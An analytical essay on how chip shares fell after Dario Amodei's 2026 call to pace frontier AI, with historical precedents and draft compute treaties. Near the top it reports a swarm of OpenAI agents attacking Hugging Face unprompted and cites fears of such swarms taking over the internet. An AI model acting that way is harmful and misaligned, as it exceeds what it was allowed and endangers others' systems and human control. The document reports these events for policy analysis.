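In September 2026 the pressure to slow AI came from some of the chip industry's customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on Saturday 12 September arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and several of his rivals agreed. On Monday investors sold chip shares from Seoul to New York.

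### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and he feared this could outrun people's ability to control it. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei thought within 6–12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

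He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

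As Amodei summarises them, none of these steps limits how many chips anyone may buy or make. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would use the extra time for work such as testing models and studying their internal workings, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

In November Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". It also described the September plan as "holding the line on export controls", so the only compute restriction he clearly supported was a limit on where chips could go. He now proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. This could become a compute cap if legislators measured speed by the computing power used in training, but he had not asked for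 that in September.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Seoul Shinmun (2026).

### Closing prices on Monday

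Memory makers fell much further than TSMC. The table combines closing figures from Lianhe Zaobao's *AI巨头吁放慢先进模型研发 亚洲半导体股普遍下跌*, etnet's *【ＡＩ】全球AI核心決策層認同AI需放緩，日韓科技股齊暴跌* (2026), Nieuws.nl's *Chipbedrijven noteren flink lager, AEX sluit met klein verlies* (2026) and udn's *三大法人連三賣再砍497億元！台股續挫322點 量能急凍至6,309億元*.

| Share or index | Market | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Tokyo | −10.72% |
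| Kioxia | Tokyo | −6.37% |
| SK hynix | Seoul | −6.35% |
| ASML | Amsterdam | −6.1% |
| Samsung | Seoul | −4.05% |
| Kospi index | Seoul | −3.26% |
| Advantest | Tokyo | −2.02% |
| TSMC | Taipei | −1.24% |
| Nikkei 225 index | Tokyo | −0.81% |

In New York, which closed last, the Philadelphia semiconductor index of US-listed chip companies fell nearly 6% and TSMC's American shares fell 3.52%, as 張 (2026) reports in *科技巨擘籲放緩發展AI！ 美股費半重挫近6%、台積電ADR跌3.52％*. TSMC's small loss in Taipei therefore partly reflects the earlier close there. But its Taipei shares rose 0.21% on Tuesday instead of following the American shares down, according to udn's *台積電收高5元擋不住賣壓 台股收跌351點量能再縮*.

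Even small percentage falls meant large losses. TSMC has about 26 billion shares, judging by its dividend figures, so a fall of NT$30 a share took roughly NT$780 billion off its value, slightly more than its third-quarter net profit. The Taiwanese government's development fund, which holds 6% of TSMC, lost about NT$47 billion on paper. ASML has 388 million shares, according to wallstreet-online's *ASML Holding Aktie mit deutlichem Kursrutsch* (2026), and the fall cost its shareholders around €35 billion, more than the company's sales in 2025.

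### Separating the essay from other news

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a share's movement a piece of news caused. They first work out how the share usually moves with the market, then subtract the movement they would have expected on the day:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ)

Here R is the share's actual return and Rₘ is the market's. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period, and β measures how strongly the share responds to the market. The Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large eurozone companies, fell 1.02% on 14 September. If we assume for illustration that ASML normally moves 1.5% for every 1% move in that index and that α is zero, it should have fallen about 1.5%, which leaves an abnormal return of −4.6%. Researchers then check whether 4.6% is large compared with the share's ordinary unexplained movements.

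The Kospi is a poor benchmark for SK hynix because SK hynix and Samsung make up so much of the index. If the two companies made up half of its value, their falls alone would have taken about 2.6% off the index, and the other Korean shares would have fallen only about 1.3% on average. Subtracting the Kospi's fall from SK hynix's would hide much of the effect the study was trying to measure.

An event study also needs a period in which nothing else important happened to the company, and the weekend of 12 and 13 September did not meet that requirement. Saudi Arabia had closed a pipeline that lets oil bypass the Strait of Hormuz, and the price of Brent crude rose 1.0% on Monday to $105.68 a barrel. Higher oil prices raised fears of inflation. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5%, its highest since October 2023, according to 張. Higher yields make distant future profits worth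 less today, so they tend to hurt fast-growing technology companies more than others.

The US Federal Reserve was also due to decide on interest rates that Wednesday. But investors had expected a rise for days, and an event study should count only new information. Before Monday's trading in Taipei, they put the chance of a quarter-point rise at about 86%, according to udn's *AI疑慮衝擊電子權值股！台股開低一度急殺近690點 跌破46K及月線*. By the close in New York, they put it at about 92%. If the two figures are comparable, the expected interest rate rose by only 0.06 × 0.25, or 0.015 percentage points. Monday therefore brought little news about the Fed's decision, though bond yields may still have affected share prices.

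Taiwan's futures market gives a rough idea of how shares would have moved without the weekend's news. In Friday's overnight session, which ended before Amodei published his essay, index futures rose more than 400 points. On Monday the Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, fell 322 points. The difference between the two moves is about 1.6% of the index. It excludes the effect of Friday's unexpectedly high American inflation figures, which investors knew before the session ended, but includes any effect of the Saudi pipeline news as well as the essay.

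Some other shares rose, which suggests that there was no general panic. Dow Jones Newswires' *MÄRKTE ASIEN/Uneinheitlich* (2026) reports that the Topix, a broad index of Tokyo shares, rose 0.7% while the Nikkei fell. In Taiwan, all 13 listed financial groups rose. Oil alone probably would not produce that pattern, but bond yields could, since higher interest rates often help banks and hurt technology shares.

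Some companies also had their own troubles. SoftBank, the biggest drag on the Nikkei, is one of OpenAI's main investors. It probably fell partly because Altman had just said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. Fear that price rises were near their peak hurt memory shares in Taiwan, according to SETN's *盤後／台股跌322點 成交值創今年第3低原因曝* (2026). That may help explain why SK hynix fell so much more than TSMC. But SK hynix's profits also depend more on scarcity, so its shareholders had more reason to fear weaker demand.

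TSMC fell more on Friday, by 1.63%, before anyone had read the essay, than it did on Monday. udn's *台積電收低40元拉低指數下跌755點 金融撐盤擋不住大盤下探月線* describes worries about oil, inflation and bond yields that Friday. TSMC's fall on Monday may therefore have had little to do with Amodei. The evidence that the essay mattered is stronger for ASML and the memory makers, whose shares fell far more than the wider market on a day when brokers and reporters in several countries named it as a cause. It probably accounts for a good part of their losses, though nobody can give a reliable percentage.

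The losses are also weak evidence of how damaging investors thought a slowdown would be, because a share price reflects both the size of a possible loss and its likelihood. A 6% fall in SK hynix is consistent with investors seeing a 10% chance that the company would lose 60% of its value, or a 60% chance that it would lose 10%.

Investors' fear did not last long. In Taiwan, dealers still blamed the AI leaders for Tuesday's losses (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan shares close lower as tech stocks fall on AI concerns*, 2026). By Friday Dutch chip shares were continuing to recover, despite interest-rate rises by major central banks (Nieuws.nl, *Chipbedrijven zetten herstel voort na AI-zorgen, AEX sluit lager*, 2026). On 22 September the Taiex reached a record high during trading (Focus Taiwan, *Taiex closes slightly higher after surging to record intraday high*, 2026). Investors may have decided that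 AI companies would keep buying chips, or that Trump's rejection of the call had made a slowdown less likely.

### The larger fall in October

On 13 October the Kospi dropped 7%, more than twice as much as on 14 September. Samsung and SK hynix each fell more than 8%, and Kioxia more than 12%. These figures come from a Bloomberg report in Mint and may differ from the closing figures.

Investors were worried about financing and competition. Hock Tan, chief executive of the American chip designer Broadcom, had said that financing data centres might become a bigger problem than chip shortages, and compared the mood among investors to a casino. The data-centre company Firmus Grid had abandoned a share offering the week before. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had reportedly made progress on a design that Samsung and SK hynix were also developing. By then the Kospi had fallen by a third from its June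 record.

Nieuws.nl's *Chipbedrijven onder druk door zorgen over AI-investeringen* reports that ASML lost over 4% two days later because of similar doubts about AI investment. A fall of around 3% in the Kospi was not unusual. On 5 November 2025 it was down 3.54% in early afternoon trading because investors thought AI shares had become too expensive, according to The Korea Herald. Calls to slow AI for safety reasons can frighten these shareholders, but so can several other things, and commercial trouble has frightened them more than those calls have.

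In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and cancelled the release of a new one, which should have been a more direct threat to chip demand than an essay. But measuring how investors reacted would again require separating the news from interest rates. On 23 September, shortly before the pause, the ten-year US yield passed 5.13%, its highest since July 2007, and Taiwanese shares fell the next day (SETN's *台股收盤／台股收跌132點！台積電跌25元壓盤 載板、散熱走強*). Bloomberg's account of the October slide does not mention OpenAI's pause.

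### Would slower models mean fewer data centres?

Several analysts thought investors had overreacted to Amodei. A strategist at Tiger Brokers told Lianhe Zaobao that companies might shift spending from training new models to running existing ones for more users and making them more reliable. Charu Chanana of Saxo, an investment bank, said that suppliers of memory, networking, cooling and power equipment already had many projects under way. Seoul Shinmun found no sign that AI companies had cut their investment or were about to.

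The argument depends on whether companies can put the same chips to other uses. Suppose an AI company uses 40 of every 100 new chips to develop models and 60 to serve customers. If it halves its development work, it frees 20 chips. If it needs 15 of those to serve customers, it orders only 5% fewer chips, and during a shortage another buyer would take the five it no longer orders. Safety testing also uses some computing power.

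But the analysts' argument has limits, since many customers pay for AI because each new model can do more than the last. If improvements came more slowly, AI companies might earn less than they had promised their lenders, and new data centres would be harder to finance. Amodei's plan could therefore reduce chip orders without restricting chips. OpenAI's postponed share listing might also reduce them if it left the company with less money for computing power. A strategist at the Japanese bank Nomura told etnet that worries about AI safety had clouded the earnings prospects of chip and data-centre companies.

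Projects already under way protect suppliers for a year or two, but AI companies could later keep their servers longer before replacing them. ASML and Tokyo Electron would be affected early because they depend on chipmakers expanding. A legal cap on the use of compute would be harsher, since companies that reached the limit could not switch their chips from training to serving customers.

### Who spoke for and against a slowdown

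The best-documented rejections came from governments and state media outside the four economies. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and warned that limits on American AI would only help China. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Germany also opposed a halt, saying Europe could not afford one, according to a summary on wallstreet-online. All three objected on grounds of national competition and did not mention chipmakers' sales. Trump's position still benefited chip producers, as had his decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

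SK hynix had already answered a related worry when it presented its second-quarter results in July. IBTimes Australia's *SK Hynix ADRs Fall More Than 6% as Memory Rally Breaks* reports that the company's executives denied that data-centre leasing and more efficient models meant lower investment. They said customers were earning money from equipment they had already built, and that the largest ones still wanted more memory. The company was forecasting sales, six weeks before the essay, and was not addressing whether AI developers should slow down. TSMC's plan in October for 13 more plants in Taiwan likewise shows confidence in demand but does not indicate a view on safety.

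Most of the people who discussed chip demand in reports on Monday's losses were brokers and investment strategists. Market reporters usually call brokers first, so ministers, central bankers, chip companies and unions in the four economies may also have had something to say. Workers had other disputes to settle, too. Focus Taiwan reported in a headline on 15 September that the union at Micron's Taiwanese operations had rejected a one-time reward package.

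Chip producers had good reasons to stay out of the argument. Amodei's plan contained no rule about chips that they could ask a legislature to change, whereas the Dutch had a specific bill to oppose, the MATCH Act. Opposing Amodei would also have meant publicly contradicting the heads of companies that use their chips. A campaign would have gained them little because the American president had already rejected a slowdown.

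Shareholders can protect themselves by selling, which costs much less than lobbying but doesn't stop a policy. The buyer then takes on the stake at a lower price. Foreign investors sold a net NT$37 billion of Taiwanese shares on 14 September, less than half the NT$89 billion they sold the previous Friday.

Who buys shares in a sell-off may matter politically. During the sell-off in November 2025, foreigners sold a net 2.35 trillion won of Korean shares by early afternoon, and Korean retail investors bought almost exactly that amount. If small investors do the same when they fear a compute limit, shares will move from foreigners to people who can vote in Korean elections.

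## How earlier limits treated producers: chips in 1986, CFCs in 1987 and oil in the climate talks

Investors who sold chip shares in September 2026 had to guess what a slowdown would cost chipmakers, because no government has yet enforced a worldwide limit on AI chips. Producers of other products have faced limits, with very different results. Japanese memory makers earned large profits under an agreement that the US government pressed on them in 1986. The American chemical company DuPont fought limits on its ozone-destroying gases and then supported them. Oil exporters have resisted climate agreements for more than thirty years.

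### Price floors for Japanese memory

Chip prices collapsed in 1985, and by the end of the year Micron and Texas Instruments were the only American companies still making DRAM for the open market. The US accused Japanese companies of dumping, which in this case meant selling below a production cost that American officials had calculated. Preliminary duties on the newest DRAMs averaged about 40%. Japan avoided permanent duties by agreeing to the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement on 30 July 1986.

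*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) describes how the agreement worked. Every quarter, the US Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company, based on the production costs the company reported. Japan's trade ministry, MITI (now METI), monitored export prices. A secret letter also recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market.

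The first minimum prices almost doubled the American price of a 256-kilobit DRAM within two months. Chips stayed cheap elsewhere, and traders reportedly bought them in Asia and smuggled them into the United States from Canada and Mexico. About 25,000 chips fit in the boot of a car, so with a price difference of $2 a chip, one carload was worth an extra $50,000.

MITI could raise export prices only by reducing supply. In February 1987 it asked companies to cut DRAM output by 10%. It could not legally force them, although it could delay their export licences, and many ignored the request at first. They cooperated more after April, when President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, writes that MITI also guided investment in new factories, reportedly into 1988.

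The price floors may have discouraged investment too. Chipmakers often sell a new chip below its average cost at first and profit later as they learn to get more working chips from each wafer. *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, a discussion paper from the research network CEPR, argues that the price floors therefore forced companies to build less capacity.

DRAM usually gets cheaper every year, but the price of a 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, according to Irwin. Flamm found that spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, roughly quadrupled in early 1988.

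### Who gained, and how much the agreement mattered

Market analysts cited by Irwin estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in 1988 from one-megabit DRAMs alone. They would have earned some of that without the agreement, since computer sales were booming. The economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott roughly estimated that the agreement itself gave foreign producers an extra $835 million and American chipmakers an extra $260 million, and cost buyers $1.2 billion.

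On these figures, almost everything buyers lost went to producers. Flamm thinks a memory cartel can do much more damage than that, because some buyers don't buy chips they would have bought at the old price, and nobody gains from those lost sales. *Flawed Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that his later book on the agreement found producers' gains to be much smaller than buyers' losses. The estimates differ on how much of the buyers' losses benefited nobody, but in all of them Japanese producers gained. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, also finds that they gained, and adds that Japanese computer makers did too, because the price floor did not apply in Japan.

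Irwin and Flamm differ on why prices rose so much in 1988. Irwin thinks the boom in computer sales was the main cause and that MITI's production cuts contributed. Flamm does not rank the causes. He says any combination of three may have been at work: producers misjudged demand, MITI held back output and investment, and Japanese companies used their dominance to charge more. Tech Monitor supports the idea that producers misjudged demand, noting that they built their one-megabit production lines in 1985–86, when overcapacity was hurting them.

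The agreement also covered EPROMs, another type of memory chip, but their prices did not soar. This, too, suggests that the price floors were not enough on their own to cause a steep rise. Irwin attributes the difference to the several American companies that still made EPROMs, which left Japanese companies with less power over the market.

Flamm's evidence of collusion is strongest for 1989. Demand was weakening and factories had spare capacity, yet chips still sold above the American price floors while Japan's big producers cut output. One executive told him that if he lowered his prices, a rival whose headquarters he could see from the window would do the same. Another person described meetings where managers from the major companies had printouts of one another's production and capacity.

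In 1981, Japanese companies had tried to hold back production without government help. NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu froze their output of a new DRAM, but Oki and Mitsubishi soon announced increases and the effort failed. Flamm concludes that restraint lasted only when officials stepped in, and that the 1986 agreement at least helped the companies move towards sharing the market. Irwin also takes the evidence of collusion seriously, so the two disagree mostly about how much demand mattered in 1988.

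Irwin says high prices also sped up the entry of South Korea's Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, which the agreement did not cover. The memory businesses of Goldstar and Hyundai later merged to form what is now SK hynix, so the limit on Japanese chips helped both of today's largest HBM makers.

Those who lost from the agreement took longer to organise. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a computer makers' group that campaigned against the agreement, and the two governments dropped the price floors when they renewed it in 1991. American chip-equipment makers had objected even before the agreement, because they would lose orders if Japanese investment slowed.

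### Quota rent in numbers

Japanese makers profited because scarcity raised prices and they kept the extra money. A limit's effect on profits depends heavily on its form. In an invented example, a maker sells 100 units at 10 each and spends 6 to produce each one, for a profit of 400.

If a government limits production to 80 units and the price rises to 14, the maker earns

80 × (14 − 6) = 640

If the government instead limits what buyers may use, sales also fall to 80, but the maker has to compete for fewer orders. If the price drops to 7, it earns

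80 × (7 − 6) = 80

The world gets 80 units in both cases, and the maker earns eight times as much in the first.

The gain from a production limit depends on how buyers react to higher prices. Flamm estimated that a 1% price increase reduced demand for one-megabit DRAMs by about 1.5%. At that rate, cutting supply to 80 would raise the price only to about 11.60. The gain also depends on fixed costs, so the last column below assumes that half of the maker's original costs are fixed.

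| Case | Units sold | Price | Profit, no fixed costs | Profit, half of costs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 400 | 400 |
| Production limit, large price rise | 80 | 14 | 640 | 580 |
| Production limit, Flamm's demand estimate | 80 | 11.60 | 448 | 388 |
| Limit on buyers | 80 | 7 | 80 | 20 |

Even a production limit can leave a chipmaker slightly worse off if its fixed costs are high and its buyers are sensitive to price. Flamm's estimate is more than thirty years old, and AI companies may be less sensitive to price while they are short of chips. But they would have more time to adjust to a permanent quota, for example by designing systems that need less memory.

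The result also depends on who holds the permits. Suppose several makers must bid for the right to produce those 80 units, which sell for 14. Each permit is worth up to 8, so the government could collect most of the 640, but bidding might be weak with only three large HBM makers. The government could instead give the permits away and tax each unit by 3. Buyers would still pay 14, because supply would not change, and the makers would keep 400, the same amount they earned before the limit.

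Permits to use chips create a similar gain for buyers. If 80 units are worth 14 each to permit holders but cost only 7, the permit holders gain 560. A compute cap that gave hyperscalers permits based on their existing data centres could therefore offset part of their losses, while chipmakers would receive nothing. Hyperscalers and their suppliers might then stop lobbying on the same side.

In 1986 the alternative to price floors was import duties, which the US Treasury would have collected. The agreement left that money with Japanese companies, so they had good reason to prefer the agreement to duties, even though it restricted their exports.

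A quota on AI chips would help producers in some of the same ways. HBM has fewer makers than DRAM had in the 1980s, and a new factory takes years to build, so competitors could not quickly replace the missing supply. But the Japanese cuts were modest and came shortly before a boom. A treaty meant to stop the growth of AI would last longer and could leave half-built factories without work. It might limit the use of chips as well as their production, leaving buyers little reason to bid prices up. And if China stayed outside the treaty, its memory maker CXMT could gain as Samsung did.

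### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the case for regulation and in 1980 helped found an industry group to oppose it. Around the same time the company scaled back its search for substitutes, which would cost several times as much as CFCs and attract few customers while CFCs were legal.

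In September 1986 DuPont backed international limits on CFCs. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, although nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. DuPont also faced the prospect of stricter American rules that would not apply to its European competitors. A treaty would apply to them too, and would create a market for CFC substitutes.

Some critics have concluded that DuPont changed its mind to sell those substitutes. That was probably part of the reason, but the company had no replacement ready for large-scale sale in 1986. In early March 1988 it was still refusing a request from American senators to stop making CFCs. It announced a complete phase-out later that month, days after an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The science and the threat of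 regulation seem to have mattered too.

As signed in September 1987, the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels and then halve both by the end of the 1990s. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The European Community had initially proposed capping production capacity instead, which would have let European producers increase output because they had idle plants. A chip agreement that limited the number of factories rather than chips would have the same problem.

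In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave CFC producers free permits based on their 1986 production. It estimated that scarcity could bring them extra profits of $1.8 billion to $7.2 billion by 2000. Congress responded in 1989 with a tax that started at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs, which was more than the chemicals usually cost. The tax took much of the expected windfall. If it also raised prices more than scarcity alone would have, it gave customers a further reason to switch to substitutes.

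DuPont did not turn against the Montreal Protocol when Congress taxed its windfall from the limits on CFCs. Its future sales depended on CFC substitutes, which the tax made more competitive. This weakens the idea that producers will accept a production limit only if they can keep the extra profit it creates.

Chipmakers have no substitute product as good as the one DuPont had for CFCs. Refrigerators still needed a coolant after the 1987 CFC treaty, so DuPont could sell a more expensive gas to the same customers. A compute cap is meant to reduce how much computing chipmakers' customers do. Samsung and SK hynix could move some HBM production to ordinary memory, but the extra supply would lower the price of ordinary memory. TSMC is better placed because phone and computer makers could use some of its freed capacity, but it would still struggle to find other work for its AI packaging lines.

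The closest equivalent to DuPont's new gases might be a chip that inspectors could monitor. If a treaty required data centres to replace their accelerators with monitored ones, Nvidia and its suppliers would gain a large new market. They might then support the treaty, particularly if it let them keep selling a reasonable number of chips each year.

Chipmakers also have more money at stake than CFC producers did. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, while chips earn Samsung almost all of its profit. The Montreal Protocol's fund for developing countries later agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC production. SK hynix earned more than that combined in an average half-day in the third quarter of 2026, so compensating its shareholders for a strict compute cap would cost far more.

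### Oil exporters in the climate talks

Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) have cut oil production many times to raise prices. But most climate policies reduce demand for oil, which tends to lower the price exporters receive. If importing countries reduce demand with a tax, their governments also collect money that exporters think should be theirs. OPEC has complained for decades about how much European governments earn from taxes on petrol.

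Oil exporters, led by Saudi Arabia, have asked for protection against lost income since UN climate negotiations began in 1991. Members of the 1992 climate convention agreed to consider the needs of countries that rely on fossil fuels. Exporters sought a compensation fund in the talks on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emissions targets for rich countries. Rich countries committed only to trying to minimise the harm to them.

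Oil exporters were more successful at slowing the talks down. Before the first climate conference, in 1995, Saudi Arabia and its allies blocked a rule that would have allowed majority votes, and the negotiations have relied on consensus ever since. Exporters also insisted for years that discussions about helping poor countries adapt to climate change should advance at the same pace as discussions about lost oil income. No annual conference called for a move away from fossil fuels until 2023. In 2025, exporters helped keep a plan for that move out of the main conference decision.

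Oil exporters were not the only obstacle. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and many importing countries have been slow to give up cheap fuel. Exporters have gained little money from their efforts, though they won a permanent forum on the economic effects of climate policy, and in 2011 governments agreed on rules for projects that capture and bury carbon dioxide to earn credits under the Kyoto Protocol. Carbon capture is the closest thing exporters have to a substitute, since it could let customers keep burning oil. But it remains expensive and does not work well for cars, which use much of the world's oil.

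A worldwide cap on chip use would put chip producers in a similar position and give them reason to demand compensation, exemptions or a slower timetable. Those with large, recent investments would probably object most strongly, because they would still have factories to pay for.

But three of the four economies are much less dependent on chips than Saudi Arabia was on oil when the climate talks began. Even South Korea, where chips now make up half of exports, has large car, shipbuilding and chemical industries. Japan and the Netherlands are even more diversified. Taiwan is the most likely exception, but it might have no formal way to block an agreement because it is not a member of the United Nations.

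Oil exporters can also wait longer. Oil left in the ground can still be sold decades later, although perhaps for less, whereas an idle chip factory can become outdated within a few years. A delay in orders would therefore hurt chipmakers sooner. If the alternative were years of uncertainty about how many AI chips they could sell, they would also have more reason than oil exporters to accept a clear limit and convert their factories to other products.

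## What producers have signed and what a compute treaty would ask of them

No government has yet proposed a worldwide limit on compute to chip producers. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have signed an agreement with the United States to protect AI supply chains, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles without signing. The agreement does not restrict compute, but its commitments could help or hinder a later treaty that does.

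### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make the United States and its partners less dependent on China for minerals, chips and other things that AI needs. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore signed the founding declaration. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea, other U.S. partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race* (2025), the signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands and protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity. They also promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

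Signing Pax Silica creates few obligations. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* notes that members accept no legally binding restrictions and need not contribute money. These light terms probably helped the group grow within a year to 26 signatories, the number given in The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, a Hong Kong editorial.

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica on 24 June 2026, when its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU at about the same time (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Van Gerven's *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the Dutch had already joined, but Korea JoongAng Daily's account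 of the same summit says they attended without signing.

On the same trip to Washington, Sjoerdsma lobbied against the MATCH Act. He evidently saw no contradiction between joining an American chip alliance, Pax Silica, and opposing an American chip law. His government expected Pax Silica to bring more AI financing and high-tech jobs, but expected the MATCH Act to reduce ASML's sales.

Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports that Taiwan has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, although it received an invitation and took part in summit sessions. Focus Taiwan reported that, in a joint statement with the United States on 27 January 2026, Taiwan agreed to "endorse the principles" of the declaration and to work closely with the signatories. Some members may not want to sign alongside a government they do not recognise.

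### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten Pax Silica members signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, expected the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden to sign within days. The following week, The Standard still reported ten signatories.

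The full text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mostly defines what the members want to protect. Sensitive technologies include materials, components and the means to produce them, if their theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and data networks. The signatories call protecting these things "a shared endeavor" and plan five working groups on innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security.

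The definition of sensitive technologies also covers those whose "misuse" could threaten members' security. A government that feared losing control of AI could argue that an unsafe training run misuses chips. But the signatories gave no sign that they meant this, and one of their working groups is supposed to promote "pro-innovation" policy.

In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries went further and signed a separate Pax Silica declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Any producing country that signed it could cite it as a reason to refuse a compute cap, though the declaration would not legally prevent the country from accepting one.

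One Pax Silica project could even help enforce a cap. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids to build a "Silicon Highway", a system for verifying sensitive cargo with cryptographic records and AI risk assessments, starting in Panama. An agency tracking AI chips from a Korean or Taiwanese factory to a data centre would need a similar system. But the project may not get far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not confirm that anyone had received the grant of up to $50 million, or how much of a planned $250 million Pax Silica fund the government had spent.

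China regards the group as an attempt to exclude it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the members of building "an exclusive small circle". In July 2026 China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which soon had 37 members. A worldwide compute cap would have to include countries from both groups. Kazakhstan already belongs to both, so joining one does not rule out cooperating with the other.

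### The Paris Declaration

Japan and the Netherlands have also made promises about AI safety in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which they signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 with seven other countries and nine companies. South Korea, Taiwan and the United States are not among the signatories.

The signatories plan common methods for testing the most advanced models and a system for sharing warnings about serious incidents. They name loss of control among the risks. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training. But the declaration doesn't limit the size of training runs or set any rules about chips.

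The companies that signed the declaration include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but no chip or equipment maker. Japan and the Netherlands could therefore support it without asking anything of Tokyo Electron or ASML. Their support is weak evidence that either government would accept a compute cap.

### Two draft treaties

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. They published a draft treaty on the book's website. Two months later, researchers at their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, released a longer draft by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

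The longer draft also sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations on further training of an existing model. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors monitor. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so it would be hard to break the main limit with unmonitored chips. By the measure the US government used for its 2025 quotas, four of Nvidia's GB300s outperform 15 H100s, so almost any new AI server would need monitoring.

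Neither draft would stop companies from running existing models. This matters to chipmakers because *If Anyone Builds It* favors keeping most factories in production. The book's website explains that AI chips have many uses besides building more dangerous AI, and that inspectors could prevent the dangerous uses.

Inspectors would start with HBM production, processor fabrication, packaging, testing, server assembly and important inputs such as EUV machines. The authors think inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large amounts of HBM and their matrix-multiplication circuits. The authors estimate that only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used for most AI chips. That number is probably too low now, since newer accelerators use TSMC's three-nanometre process, which the company is bringing to more sites.

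| Clause | TSMC | Samsung and SK hynix | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Fewer orders for AI chips | Fewer orders for HBM and server memory | Fewer machines for new plants |
| Monitoring of production | Inspectors follow AI chips through fabrication and packaging | Inspectors monitor HBM lines | Inspectors track EUV machines and perhaps other tools |
| Sales to treaty members | Officials normally approve AI chips | HBM probably gets the same treatment as AI chips | Officials review sales without presuming approval |
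| Sales to non-members | No AI chips | Probably no HBM | No equipment for making AI chips |
| Fallback: no new AI chips | Plants make other chips or close | HBM lines probably convert or close | Little reason for customers to expand |

The drafts treat equipment more strictly than chips because equipment lasts longer. An accelerator is useful for only a few years, but a country could join the treaty, build chip factories with imported machines and then withdraw. ASML would therefore need approval for sales to Taiwan and South Korea, where its best customers are, as well as to China. The treaty might still let Dutch officials judge each export licence separately, as their government wants.

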